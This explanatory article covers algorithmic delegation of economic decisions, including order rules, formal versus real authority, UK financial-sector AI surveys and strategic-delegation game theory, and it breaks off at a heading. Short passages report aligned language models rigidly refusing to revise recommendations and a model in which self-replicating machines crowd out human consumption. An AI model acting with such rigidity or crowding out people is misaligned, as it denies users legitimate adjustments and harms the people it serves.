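# Algorithmic delegation of economic management decisions by governments and firms

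## What it means to hand an economic decision to an algorithm

Algorithmic delegation means using a computer procedure to make an economic decision that a person would otherwise make, such as what price to charge, when to sell a share, how much stock to order, or whether to grant a loan. An algorithm is a set of exact steps that turns data into an answer. It may be one line of arithmetic or a system with billions of adjustable numbers. Firms delegate far more than governments do. When governments delegate, the algorithm may be a policy rule, which is a formula that turns economic data into a policy setting such as an interest rate.

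Strictly, a decision is delegated to an algorithm when the algorithm's output takes effect as the decision, even if a person can later override it. If a person reads the output and then decides, the algorithm provides decision support. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, so it helps to break a single decision into its parts.

### The stages of one decision

A shop that sells coffee might restock it by an order-up-to rule. Each evening, the shop orders enough to bring its stock, including deliveries still on the way, back up to a target level. If the target is 100 bags, with 35 in stock and 20 on order, the rule gives an order of 100 − (35 + 20) = 45 bags.

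The process starts with a forecast. The level of 100 might stand for 80 bags of expected sales before the next delivery can arrive, plus a buffer of 20. The arithmetic turns this forecast into a recommendation to order 45 bags. The decision is the step that makes the recommendation the shop's order, and execution is sending that order to the supplier. Some weeks later there may be a review, in which somebody compares orders with sales and perhaps changes the level to 90 or 110.

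The owner can stop the handover at any of these stages. Software could produce the forecast and leave the rest to the manager, or it could recommend 45 and wait for the manager to decide. It could also do everything up to execution and leave a person only the review. If it adjusts its own target level from past errors, it takes over the review as well. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) makes a similar division. It separates acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and allows each function its own level of automation within the same system. The question of whether a shop "uses an algorithm" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the stage.

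Now suppose the manager knows that the council will close the street next week, but the software's data doesn't include this. The closure means that sales before the next delivery will be nearer 50 bags than 80, so with the same buffer the target should be 70 and the right order is 15.

If the manager must approve each order, an attentive manager cuts the algorithm's order from 45 bags to 15, but no order goes out when the manager is at home with flu. If the manager may override the algorithm, the order for 45 goes out at six o'clock unless somebody stops it. An attentive manager still gets 15 bags, but an absent one gets 45. If the manager never reviews orders, 45 bags arrive regardless of what anyone in the shop knew about the street. The algorithm's calculation is the same in all three cases, but the result differs when the manager does nothing, which happens fairly often when people have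 a lot of orders to review.

Deakin University's *Automation framework* (2018), which counts 19 levels of automation in the literature, has separate entries for systems that execute with human approval, systems that execute unless a human vetoes, and systems that execute and then inform the human. On the strict definition, only the first is decision support. A shop that lets an algorithm act unless the manager vetoes has delegated the decision, even if the manager uses the veto every day.

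### Who decides when a person signs

Requiring a manager's approval can give a misleading picture of who makes the decisions. A manager who must approve 4,000 orders in an hour formally decides every one, but has less than a second to consider each.

Economists have had a vocabulary for this since Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a boss and a subordinate choose one project from several that look alike at first. The boss learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and both can raise their chances by costly effort. A boss who knows the values picks her own favourite. A boss who does not know them accepts the subordinate's proposal, since by choosing blind she might do worse. Say her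 favourite project is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth on average a fraction α of that. While she keeps the right to decide, her expected gain is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B,

less the cost of her own effort. The second term is where the subordinate has real authority. With E = 0.1 and e = 0.9, the subordinate's proposal goes through in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and the boss makes her own choice in 10%. In the other 9% neither knows enough and nothing happens. Her formal authority covers every case.

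In the model, a boss with many subordinates learns less about each one's projects, so overload shifts real authority downwards. Urgency does the same, because a short deadline leaves time only for a cursory look. Both results apply directly to reorder software, since firms tend to buy algorithms for decisions that are numerous and urgent, where a manager's signature gives the least real control. *The Mills Review* (Mills 2026), a study for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, likewise says that human oversight can weaken when reviewers have too much to review, lack the right information or rely too readily on the algorithm's output.

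The analogy between a subordinate and an algorithm fails when it comes to effort. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss gains something by giving up formal authority because a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to search for good projects. A formula makes no more effort when nobody can overrule it, so this reason for delegating doesn't apply. The remaining reasons are to save the manager's time and to use any advantage the algorithm has in accuracy or speed. A formula also has no career or private comforts to protect, but its results can still differ from what the owner wants if the designer gave it the wrong target. For example, a formula designed only to avoid empty shelves may order too much coffee when the coffee goes stale in a month.

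When a firm buys its software, that designer works for another company. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the idea of real authority to commercial language models, which are trained on huge bodies of text and which managers now consult for advice. Park argues that a model that picks the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority, even where managers still sign off on the decision. The firm can change its prompts and procedures, but it cannot change the leanings that the vendor trained into the model. Park calls this "stacked delegation", in which the firm hands judgement to a system whose limits a third party sets.

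Park tested how firmly those limits hold by giving 20 two-option decision scenarios to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before alignment and one from after. Alignment is the training a vendor uses to tune a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The aligned Llama was much less able than the unaligned one to change its recommendation, even when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. GPT and Claude were about as rigid as the aligned Llama or more so, but the comparison isolates the cause only for Llama, because the unaligned versions of the other two are not open to test. The experiment also did not measure how often managers follow the models' recommendations.

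Aghion and Tirole suggest that an outsider could find out who really decides by counting how often superiors overrule proposals, correcting for those that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. With algorithms, a low count is ambiguous for another reason. If the coffee manager changes two orders in a thousand, the orders may be excellent, or the manager may have stopped reading them. Planting a few absurd orders among the real ones would show whether the manager still reads them.

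### Degrees of autonomy and kinds of algorithm

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA, provides a usable scale of how much an organisation has handed over to algorithms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) sets out the scale's four degrees. The shop examples below are illustrations.

| Degree | What the algorithm does | What the person does | In the coffee shop |
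|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Forecasts or recommends | Decides | Software suggests 45 bags and the manager places the order |
| Action within preset rules | Decides and acts inside fixed limits | Sets the limits in advance | Software orders by the formula, from the usual supplier, never more than 60 bags |
| Conditional autonomy | Acts by itself except at certain steps | Approves those steps | Software chooses suppliers and orders, but needs approval above £1,000 |
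| Broad autonomy | Starts and carries out actions | Has little involvement at the time | Software switches supplier and changes the shelf price, and the manager reads a summary on Friday |

One organisation can use several degrees of delegation at once. Broad autonomy is rare, reported by 2% of the firms that completed the full survey. The rows are ordered by how much room the algorithm has to choose its own actions, not by how closely people supervise it. For example, a formula operating within preset limits may send a million orders that nobody reads, while a system one row further down has to wait for a signature.

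Mills describes a similar range by the person's changing role. The person begins as an operator who uses AI as a tool, then becomes a collaborator, a consultant who gives guidance, an approver who authorises key steps, and finally an observer who monitors a system that acts continuously within agreed boundaries. Mills does not expect every use to reach the final stage. He sees routine, easily reversed actions as the likely candidates for more automation, and wants stronger controls on actions that are high in value or matter to a customer's outcome.

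The algorithm can be a fixed formula or a learned model. The order-up-to rule is a fixed formula written by a person. The same inputs always give the same answer, and anyone can check the 45 by hand. A learned model gets its rule from past data. It might estimate coffee sales from three years of receipts and weather records, and set the target at 100 today and 112 tomorrow. The manager sees the new target but cannot easily trace how the model reached it. According to Mills, both kinds have long supported credit scoring, underwriting and fraud detection, often on well-defined tasks where they behaved predictably. A learned model can also become less reliable as products and customers change, which engineers call model drift, so the review stage matters more for it than for the order-up-to rule.

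An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal. An agent told to keep the coffee shelf full at low cost might compare suppliers, write to two of them, place an order and change the plan when a delivery fails. According to Mills, genuine agents work out how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. Mills adds that "agentic" is now used loosely, and that some products with the label are older rules-based workflows with little autonomy.

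A simple system can be given more authority over decisions than a sophisticated one. A shop may leave a one-line formula to run unwatched for ten years, while a bank may use the most capable agent on the market only to draft memos. Counting AI systems is therefore a poor way to measure delegation, because the count would include the bank's agent but not the shop's formula.

### Pressure, copying or cheaper software

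A common view is that competition and imitation push organisations to hand over more of these decisions, whether or not they want to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a strong version of the argument from competition, forecasting that companies which keep strict human oversight will probably fall behind those that cede control. This forecast combines four claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

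The first is a performance gap, a difference in results between those who delegate a decision to an algorithm and those who leave it to people. This gap is hard to observe because well-run shops may buy ordering software earlier than badly run ones, making the effects of good management look like effects of the software. A fair test compares shops that were alike beforehand or assigns the software by lottery.

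A competitive penalty is a loss that a firm or state suffers because its rivals delegate and it does not. It differs from a performance gap, which does not by itself hurt anyone who holds back. Suppose two coffee shops on the same street each earn £52,000 a year. One delegates its ordering, runs out of stock less often and earns £53,000. The other loses customers who are tired of finding its shelves empty, and its earnings fall to £50,000. The gap between them is £3,000, of which £2,000 is the penalty and £1,000 is the first shop's gain. If the second shop were in another town, it would suffer no penalty, though the first might still earn more than before. Governments lack such direct rivals, so any penalty would reach them indirectly, such as through investment that goes to another country, and would be harder to measure.

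Imitation means adopting something because others have, without one's own evidence that it pays. A shop imitates if it buys the software because every other shop in the trade magazine has it, which can happen even when the performance gap is zero or negative. If the shop instead hears about the software from a neighbour and buys it after trying it on one shelf for three months, that is not imitation in this sense. Researchers can't distinguish the two purchases using adoption dates alone.

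Delegation can also be hard to reverse. Aghion and Tirole analyse "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can step in afterwards at a cost. She overrules only when the loss she would avoid is bigger than that cost. If the coffee supplier charges £40 to cancel an order, a manager who finds £25 worth of surplus coffee in it will let it stand. Taking back the job of ordering costs more than cancelling one delivery, because somebody has to know how to estimate demand, and the person who did it before may have left. A firm in that position could keep an algorithm it would not choose again, so high adoption figures would be poor evidence that delegation is still worthwhile.

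The technology has become cheaper, and that alone can cause a steep rise in delegation, without any pressure to adopt it. Suppose there are 100 shops in 100 villages, with no competitors and no knowledge of each other. Ordering software would save each shop between £500 and £5,000 a year, with the savings spread evenly over that range. At a price of £6,000 a year, no shop buys it. At £2,750 half do, and at £300 all do. As the price fell, a chart of adoption would climb just as it would under fierce competition or a craze.

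Prices have fallen on that scale. Mills cites a 280-fold drop in the cost of running models at the level of GPT-3.5, the system behind the original ChatGPT, and says the steep part of the fall came in the two years after ChatGPT's release. Total spending on AI still appears to be rising, as firms apply it to more and harder work. That would also be expected if more uses had simply become worth their price. The explanations can operate together, since a cheaper program may lead one shop to delegate, which creates the penalty for the shop across the street.

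Separating the effect of price from that of competitive pressure requires cases where the price is the same but the pressure differs. If a shop with no rivals adopts the software as early as an otherwise similar shop on a crowded street, competition probably didn't drive either decision. If shops adopt soon after their neighbours while the price stays the same, something other than cost is influencing them, though it could be a salesman who visited the whole street in one week rather than competition.

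## Surveys of how much firms and central banks have handed over

The most detailed recent survey of how far delegation has gone covers British finance. The Bank of England and the FCA published the fourth edition of their joint AI survey on 26 October 2026. They received responses from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies, 105 of which completed the full version, which contained the detailed questions about AI agents.

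### Agents in British finance

According to DIGIT, 80% of the 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within 12 months. Some 80% (about 84 firms) reported using agents for decision support, 46% (about 48) for action within preset rules, 22% (about 23) with conditional autonomy and 2% (about 2) with broad autonomy.

DIGIT takes the 2% as a sign of how little firms let the technology decide independently. On the strict definition of delegation, however, the 46% of firms with agents that act within preset rules have also delegated something, because nobody approves those agents' decisions one by one. A firm can report several degrees of autonomy, so the percentages can't simply be added. The share of these firms that delegates to agents lies between 46%, if every firm with conditional or broad autonomy also has agents acting within preset rules, and 70% (46 + 22 + 2),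 if no firm reported more than one degree.

Most of what these firms delegate has little to do with managing money. Coding agents and office productivity agents were the most common types. About 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers, or 34% counting those that planned to. No more than 9%, or about nine firms, used agents or planned to within the coming year for any one of executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. A firm could be among the 46% because an agent runs tests on new code, while people still decide every loan. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater, among the largest names in trading, do not let AI decide trades, according to a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

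The decision-support figure may also include some delegation. A programmer who has to approve thousands of lines of code that an agent wrote overnight is in the same position as the manager with 4,000 orders to sign in an hour, but the survey would count that agent as decision support if the firm described it that way.

Firms with agents have more to say about them and may be more likely to finish a long questionnaire on the subject. Depending on how many of the 91 firms that did not complete the full survey have agents, the share across all 196 respondents could be anywhere from 43% (84/196) to 89% (175/196). The 2% figure is also uncertain because it rests on about two firms. Even if the 105 firms that completed the survey had been a random draw from a large industry, a count of two would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.2% to nearly 7%. The Bank and the FCA present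 the results as evidence about the participating firms, not as a comprehensive assessment.

These firms were also reporting to their own regulators. That gives a bank some reason to look modern and a stronger reason to look in control, so it could describe a loosely supervised agent as one that works within rules. Among the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Monitoring and reviews are how a firm would notice that an algorithm it had left alone was making poor decisions.

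### Why the 2024 figures are not a baseline

The Bank of England and the FCA published the previous edition, which had 118 respondents, in November 2024. It found that 55% of AI use cases (single applications of AI, such as a fraud filter) involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of these were semi-autonomous, making a range of decisions alone but leaving critical or ambiguous ones to people. Only 2% of all use cases were fully autonomous.

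With 2% in 2024 and 2% in 2026, it would be easy to conclude that nothing had changed. The two figures measure different things:

| | 2024 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 118 firms | 196 firms, of which 105 answered in full |
| Technology behind the autonomy figures | All AI | AI agents only |
| What the percentages count | Use cases | Firms |
| Highest degree of autonomy | Fully autonomous decision-making, 2% | Broad autonomy, 2% |

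The 2024 figure of 2% is a share of use cases, so it doesn't show how many firms have a fully autonomous system. Among 100 firms with 50 AI systems each, the share would be 2% if every firm had one fully autonomous system, but also if two firms had made all 50 of theirs autonomous and the other 98 had none. The figure also gives the most weight to the biggest institutions, because the median large international bank reported 49 use cases and the median respondent nine.

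The surveys also cover different technology. In 2024 the most common kind of model was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and works well on tables of figures such as loan records. It made up 32% of use cases, against 10% for transformers, the type behind today's chatbots. A gradient-boosting model that blocks suspicious card payments without human approval would count towards the 55% in 2024 but not towards the 2026 autonomy figures, because it is not an agent. The surveys therefore don't show that automated decision-making fell from 55% to 46%, or that it rose.

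The clearest apparent trend is in the share of firms using any AI, which rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. The regulators warn that changes in the respondents and in the survey's scope limit comparison between years. These changes can have a large effect. In 2024, 95% of insurers used AI, but only 57% of the firms that run exchanges, payments and similar infrastructure did. In a survey of just those two groups, increasing insurers from a fifth of the sample to half would raise the overall rate from 65% to 76%, as large a rise as the one between 2024 and 2026, even if no firm changed its behaviour.

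The older surveys show how well firms' plans predicted their later use of AI. In 2022, 58% of firms used AI and 14% planned to, for a total of 72%. Two years later, 75% used it. In 2024, users and planners totalled 85%, and in 2026, 86% of firms used AI. Although the respondents differed between surveys, plans predicted overall use fairly well, with slight underestimates. This lends some weight to the finding that at most 9% of firms expect to use agents for trades, payments or customer outcomes by late 2027. However, buying a first AI tool is a much smaller step than letting an agent move money, and firms' plans for agents have not yet been tested against later use.

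### The Financial Policy Committee's judgement

A count of firms gives a small credit broker the same weight as a high-street bank. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, focuses instead on whether agents are used in the functions that everyone else depends on. In November 2026 it considered that their use in systemically important functions was still limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

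This was close to its view in the spring. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee dated 1 April, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), wrote that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI "in a manner that would present systemic risk". She expected the risks to increase, potentially rapidly, because more firms intended to expand their use. By November the Bank's committee was more worried about the technology. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) pointed to recent incidents as further illustration of how hard it is to align and control agents, individually and in groups.

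The committee also has evidence beyond the survey. Breeden describes supervisors' discussions with firms, roundtables with banks and insurers, a consortium of public and private experts, and meetings with market participants that the Bank does not regulate. Supervisors can ask a follow-up question when an answer sounds too neat, which isn't possible with a questionnaire. But much of this evidence still consists of firms describing themselves. Breeden was also responding to the Treasury Committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach, so she had good reason to stress how closely it was watching.

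"Limited" is a judgement about importance and does not correspond to a percentage. The judgement could stay the same if twenty small lenders handed all their decisions to agents, but change if a single large payments bank did so. The committee is concerned that many agents, reacting to similar information, might move deposits and investments at the same time and leave banks and regulators little time to respond. Business Quarter notes that this could happen even if every agent did what its owner intended. The surveys would not detect this risk because their questions cover one firm at a time.

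### Finance worldwide

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in April 2026, surveyed 628 organisations across 151 jurisdictions. They included 203 fintechs (newer financial firms built around technology), 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 companies that sell AI, and 130 central banks and other regulators. Of the 352 financial firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 52% were adopting agentic AI. The 52% consisted of 29% of the firms that were still at the pilot stage and 23% that had gone further.

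These stages describe how widely an organisation uses a technology, not how much authority it gives the technology. A bank in which every employee has an agent that drafts memos is at an advanced stage, while one that is testing an agent to approve loans is only piloting. The 52% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these firms that delegate decisions to agents, and the actual share is probably much lower.

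The sample also leans towards firms that are enthusiastic about AI. Fintechs made up 58% of the financial firms, and 57% of fintechs were adopting agentic AI, compared with 45% of traditional institutions. If fintechs were only a fifth of the sample, the combined figure would be about 47% instead of 52%. This adjustment doesn't account for firms of either kind that saw the survey and chose not to respond.

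Use was heaviest in the back office. Among the financial firms, 79% were at least piloting AI for process automation, 75% for software engineering, 57% for fraud detection and 54% for credit risk modelling. The last two feed directly into economic decisions, but the fraud figure covers both models that block payments and models that flag them for a clerk. In software engineering, the Cambridge researchers warn that the volume and speed of AI-written code are making manual review increasingly ineffective, so a firm that requires human approval for every change may have less control than its rules suggest.

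### Central banks and regulators

Public bodies were well behind. Of the 130 central banks and regulators in the Cambridge survey, 48% were still exploring AI or not engaged with it, 33% were piloting it and 18% were scaling it up. In the same group, 46% used no cloud infrastructure and 24% used no foundation models, the large general-purpose models that chatbots and most agents run on. The survey groups central banks with other regulators, so it gives no separate figures for the institutions that set interest rates.

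The most common uses were in supervision. About 31% of the authorities had deployed or were piloting AI for market surveillance and detecting misconduct, 27% for supervising firms' defences against money laundering and 25% for consumer protection. Software that picks out suspicious trades influences whom a regulator investigates, but an official normally decides whether to open a case. Less common uses were licensing, rule-making and analysing risks to the wider financial system.

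The Bank of England's practice fits this pattern. Breeden writes that the Bank uses AI for summarising, taking notes, writing code and prediction, which can help to forecast growth in national income or distress at banks. Its supervisors are exploring language models that extract data from documents and answer questions in plain English. All of these uses support decisions that people still make, although a poor forecast could mislead the people who set interest rates.

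One possible explanation for the lag is that competition drives adoption, and a central bank has no rival that will take its customers. But the authorities also named shortages of training (48%), talent (47%) and technology (45%) as core constraints, and a public body can lack all three for reasons unrelated to competition. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing authorities with similar budgets and skills but different exposure to outside pressure.

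### Profits and motives

About 40% of respondents to the Cambridge survey reported that AI had increased their profitability, and 43% reported no change. Among organisations that spent more than $100,000 a year on AI and had reached an advanced stage, 62% reported higher profits, compared with 39% of lower spenders. This difference does not establish that spending more on AI improves performance, because firms that are already profitable can afford to spend more, and managers who have spent heavily may be inclined to see a return.

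Of the financial firms, 55% found it difficult to measure the value of AI, and among large institutions the figure was 76%. Firms that can't measure the value lack proof that the technology pays, but this does not show that they bought it because others had. Most of the firms (53%) spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, and a bank might reasonably spend that much to try something without knowing whether it works, even if no other bank had done so.

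Surveys that ask executives directly about their reasons have the same problem. FF News' *UK Financial Institutions Double Investment in AI Over the Past 12 Months* reports on an annual survey, sponsored by Lloyds Bank, of more than 100 senior decision-makers at financial institutions. It found that 63% were investing in AI, up from 32% in 2023, and 81% viewed it as a business opportunity, up from 56%. Executives might call AI an opportunity because they hope to save on paperwork or because they fear that a rival bank will use it to take their customers. The 81% would include both groups, so growth in either could explain the rise from 56%.

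The Cambridge survey gives slightly more direct evidence on whether firms adopt AI because of rivalry. Only 14% of the financial firms saw AI as transformational to their strategy and competitive advantage, while 73% named greater operational efficiency as the top benefit they expected by 2030. These answers fit cost-cutting better than competitive pressure. But a firm that adopts AI only to keep up with rivals would not expect to gain an advantage from it, and might also describe the benefit as efficiency.

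A more precise question would be whether the firm would have bought the same system at the same price if no competitor had one. The answers would still need careful interpretation, because few executives will tell a pollster that they copied a competitor, and they may not know it themselves if a consultant presented the idea as best practice.

Surveys by companies that sell the technology deserve more skepticism. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector's 'connective tissue'* reports that Finastra, a supplier of software to banks, found that 99% of British financial firms use AI. The regulators' survey of the same year found 14% not using it. Finastra's chief executive says that institutions no longer debate whether to adopt AI, a claim that helps the company sell its AI products and could lead hesitant banks to imitate others. The 99% figure should be treated as very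 weak evidence of delegation, since it counts a chatbot on one employee's desk the same as an algorithm that sets credit limits.

### Dependence on suppliers

These results show how many firms would need an outside company's cooperation to change an algorithm, but none shows a firm trying to take a decision back from one. According to DIGIT, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that British firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms classed as highly material, or most important to their business, the share rose from 35% to 53%. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the reported cloud and computing relationships.

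Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances, 凤凰网 reports. This is the stacked delegation that Park describes. It should make delegation harder to reverse, because a bank that does not know how a system reaches its answers will struggle to replace it or to train staff to do the same job. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's survey, 60% of traditional institutions, compared with 42% of regulators, were worried about losing human oversight and about "collective forgetting", the gradual loss of skills that people no longer practise.

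Worry and dependence are only indirect evidence of reversibility. A survey could measure it better by asking how long the firm could run a process by hand if the algorithm failed tomorrow, and when it last tried doing so.

### Automation that nobody counts as AI

Finance uses AI more than most other industries, so its figures don't represent business in general. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published on the British government's website, describes the sector's 75% rate of AI use in 2024 as significantly higher than the average across the economy. These rates don't measure delegation, however, and an industry that uses little AI can still delegate many decisions to algorithms.

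The 2024 survey defined AI as the simulation of human intelligence by machines, including tasks that previously required human intelligence. Lenders could reasonably disagree about whether a statistical credit score meets this definition. Some firms evidently read it broadly, because they listed linear models, which are much older than the current interest in AI. Others may have left out software that has run for so long that nobody thinks of it as intelligent.

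Suppose a lender has used a fixed scoring formula since the 1990s to accept or refuse 200,000 loan applications a year. It recently bought 20 AI tools that draft documents for staff to edit. Software decides nearly every loan, but if the lender doesn't count the formula as AI, a survey will record 20 uses of AI and no automated decisions. If it does count the formula, the survey will record automated decisions in one use case out of 21, or 5%. Both figures greatly understate how much of its decision-making the lender has automated.

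Counting decisions, or the money that depends on them, would solve this. In 2024, the closest the Bank of England and the FCA came was to ask firms to rate the impact of each use case, based on factors such as the number of customers affected and the consequences for the firm's finances. Firms rated 62% of their use cases as low-impact and 16% as high-impact. High-impact use cases were most common in general insurance, retail banking, and risk and compliance.

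## Theories of why competition or copying would spread delegation

Rivalry, copying and cheaper software could each lead the same number of firms to use algorithms, so survey counts alone can't show which was the cause. Theories of how rivalry and copying would spread algorithms differ on what happens to firms that don't use them and on whether everybody would be better off if all users stopped.

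### Growth and decline

Competition could spread delegation without any firm changing its mind. If firms that delegate grow faster than firms that don't, they gradually take over the market. Let x be the delegators' share of the market and s their yearly growth advantage, so that s = 0.02 means their sales grow two percentage points a year faster than other firms' sales. Then

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x).

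The delegators' share of sales, x, grows slowly at first because there are few delegators, and slowly near the end because few sales are left to take. The ratio of their sales to everyone else's, x/(1 − x), grows at the constant rate s. Going from 1% to 50% of the market raises this ratio from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/s years, or about 4.6/s. That is about 230 years at s = 0.02 and about 23 years at s = 0.2. At the slower rate, delegators need about 120 years just to reach 10%, and few firms or technologies last that long.

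A performance gap matters here only if it leads to faster growth. Of the two coffee shops on one street, the delegator earns £53,000 a year and the other earns £50,000. If a new shop costs £150,000 and both owners put all their earnings into opening more, the extra £3,000 pays for an additional 2% of a shop per year for each shop the delegator has, so its growth advantage is s = 0.02. If neither owner reinvests, s is zero, however good the software is. The advantage can be much larger where the fastest firm takes most of the profit, as when automated traders compete on speed.

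The share of surveyed British financial firms using any AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 86% in 2026. As a rough check, if these were market shares and rose only because AI users outgrew other firms, AI users would have had to grow about 37 percentage points a year faster. That is hard to believe, so most of the rise must have come from firms that started using AI, or from changes in who answered the survey.

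The shape of an adoption curve doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Suppose no firm grows or shrinks, but firms without the software copy firms they meet that have it. The share of firms with the software then follows the same equation, with the rate of copying in place of s. A steadily falling price can also produce an S-shaped curve, if most firms would save a moderate amount with the software and only a few would save very little or a great deal.

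Selection also favours whatever grows, which may not be what people want. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines more than replace themselves, and buyers can't perfectly tell them apart from the rest. In every stable outcome these machines take over, and human consumption falls to zero. Software that places orders doesn't reproduce, so this is a warning about a possible future economy and has little bearing on today's.

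### Delegating to influence a rival

A firm can also gain from delegating to an algorithm that is no better at the job than the firm's owner. An owner who cares only about profit can earn more by delegating to a manager or algorithm with a different goal, because that goal changes what a rival does. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm*, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, showed this for managers.

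Suppose two firms make the same product at £10 a unit, and each chooses how many units to produce. The price is £40 minus the total number of units, so the demand intercept exceeds the unit cost by 30. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂ units, the first earns

(30 − q₁ − q₂)·q₁.

Its best choice, given its rival's output, is q₁ = (30 − q₂)/2, and the rival's best choice has the same form. Both conditions hold only when each firm makes 10 units. The price is then £20, and each firm earns £10 × 10 = £100.

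Now the first firm hands the choice to an algorithm, with an instruction to treat the unit cost as £2.50 instead of £10. In Fershtman and Judd's version, the owner does this by paying the manager for a mixture of profit and sales revenue, with a weight α on profit. That is equivalent to counting only a fraction α of the costs, here a quarter. The rival sees the instruction, expects a flood of output and cuts its own production to (30 − q₁)/2. Putting this reaction into the first firm's true profit gives

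(30 − q₁ − (30 − q₁)/2)·q₁ = (15 − q₁/2)·q₁,

which is largest at q₁ = 15. The £2.50 instruction leads the algorithm to exactly that quantity. The rival makes 7.5 units and the price is £17.50, so the delegator earns £7.50 × 15 = £112.50 and the rival earns £7.50 × 7.5 = £56.25.

The rival can delegate too. If its algorithm treats the unit cost as k, the first owner's best quantity becomes 10 + k/2. When both owners reason this way, each sets its algorithm's unit cost to £4, and each firm produces 12 units. The price falls to £16, and each firm earns £6 × 12 = £72.

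When only one firm delegates, it gains £12.50 and its rival loses £43.75. Delegating is the better choice whether the rival delegates (£72 against £56.25) or not (£112.50 against £100). Both firms therefore delegate, and each ends up £28 worse off than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The fact that every firm in such a market uses algorithms does not show that the algorithms perform well. Customers benefit because they pay £16 instead of £20.

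### Why the instruction must be visible and binding

If the first firm keeps its instruction secret, the rival goes on making 10 units. The algorithm, still treating the cost as £2.50, then makes 13.75, the price falls to £16.25 and the firm earns about £86, less than the £100 it would have earned by maximising profit. An aggressive instruction raises profit only when the rival knows about it and cuts its output in response.

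In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) found that a secret contract can't commit a firm when everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of motivating the agent, and that owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. This result doesn't hold once those conditions fail. Fershtman and Judd argue that managers who meet repeatedly would eventually learn each other's incentives. Firms might likewise learn about a rival's algorithm by watching its output for a few months, though frequent updates would make this harder.

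The instruction also has to be binding. Once the rival has cut back to 7.5 units, the first owner could earn more, about £127, by overriding the algorithm and making 11.25 units instead of 15. A rival that expects the override has no reason to cut back. The power to override, which a firm would ordinarily want to keep, therefore removes the benefit of delegating here, so some firms may want delegation to be hard to reverse.

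AI may make this kind of commitment easier. Hadfield and Koh point out that an owner can choose an AI agent's preferences more freely than a human agent's. They worry this could lead to a race to the bottom in bargaining. For example, if two firms have £100 to divide and each tells its agent to accept no less than £60, they reach no deal and both get nothing. But agents that can read each other's code could also make restraint possible. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Tennenholtz (2004) in which such programs can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

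Experiments also suggest that commitment can help a group. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review games in which players must reach a joint target or risk a loss. Groups succeeded more often when members chose or programmed an agent in advance, possibly because members then couldn't react emotionally during the game. In an evolutionary model of the same game, choosing a ready-made agent did best in the long run. But most participants said they would rather play the game themselves, perhaps because the agents' gains were very unequal. Better results may therefore not be enough to make people delegate.

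Fershtman and Judd also found that the strategic motive weakens as the number of firms grows. In the example above, an owner with one rival tells the algorithm to treat the £10 cost as £4. With ten firms in the market, the figure is about £7.33, and with a hundred it is £9.70, close to the true cost. A monopolist has no strategic motive because it has no rival to influence. If this theory were the main reason firms delegate, delegation would be most common in markets with a few large firms.

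### When firms compete on price

The result changes when firms choose prices instead of quantities. If one firm commits to a high price, its rival can raise its price too, whereas a rival facing a commitment to a large output would produce less. Fershtman and Judd showed that owners want less aggressive managers when firms compete on price, and that both firms gain when both use them.

Suppose each firm sells 14 − p + 0.8r units when it charges p and its rival charges r, again at a cost of £10 a unit. Without delegation, both charge £20, sell 10 units and earn £100. If only one firm delegates, it earns most by committing its algorithm to a price of about £22.35. The rival responds by charging £20.94, takes some of the delegator's customers and earns more than the delegator. If both delegate, the price rises to about £23.64.

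| Who delegates | Firms choose quantities | Firms choose prices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | £100 each | £100 each |
| One firm | Delegator £112.50, rival £56.25 | Delegator £103.80, rival £119.70 |
| Both | £72 each | £126.40 each |

With price competition, a firm that doesn't delegate still gains when its rival does. It would gain more by delegating too, so its motive is extra profit rather than avoiding a loss. Customers lose because prices rise. Prices also rise in Brown and MacKay's model of pricing algorithms, where a firm commits in advance to how it will react to a rival's price.

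### A test on executive pay

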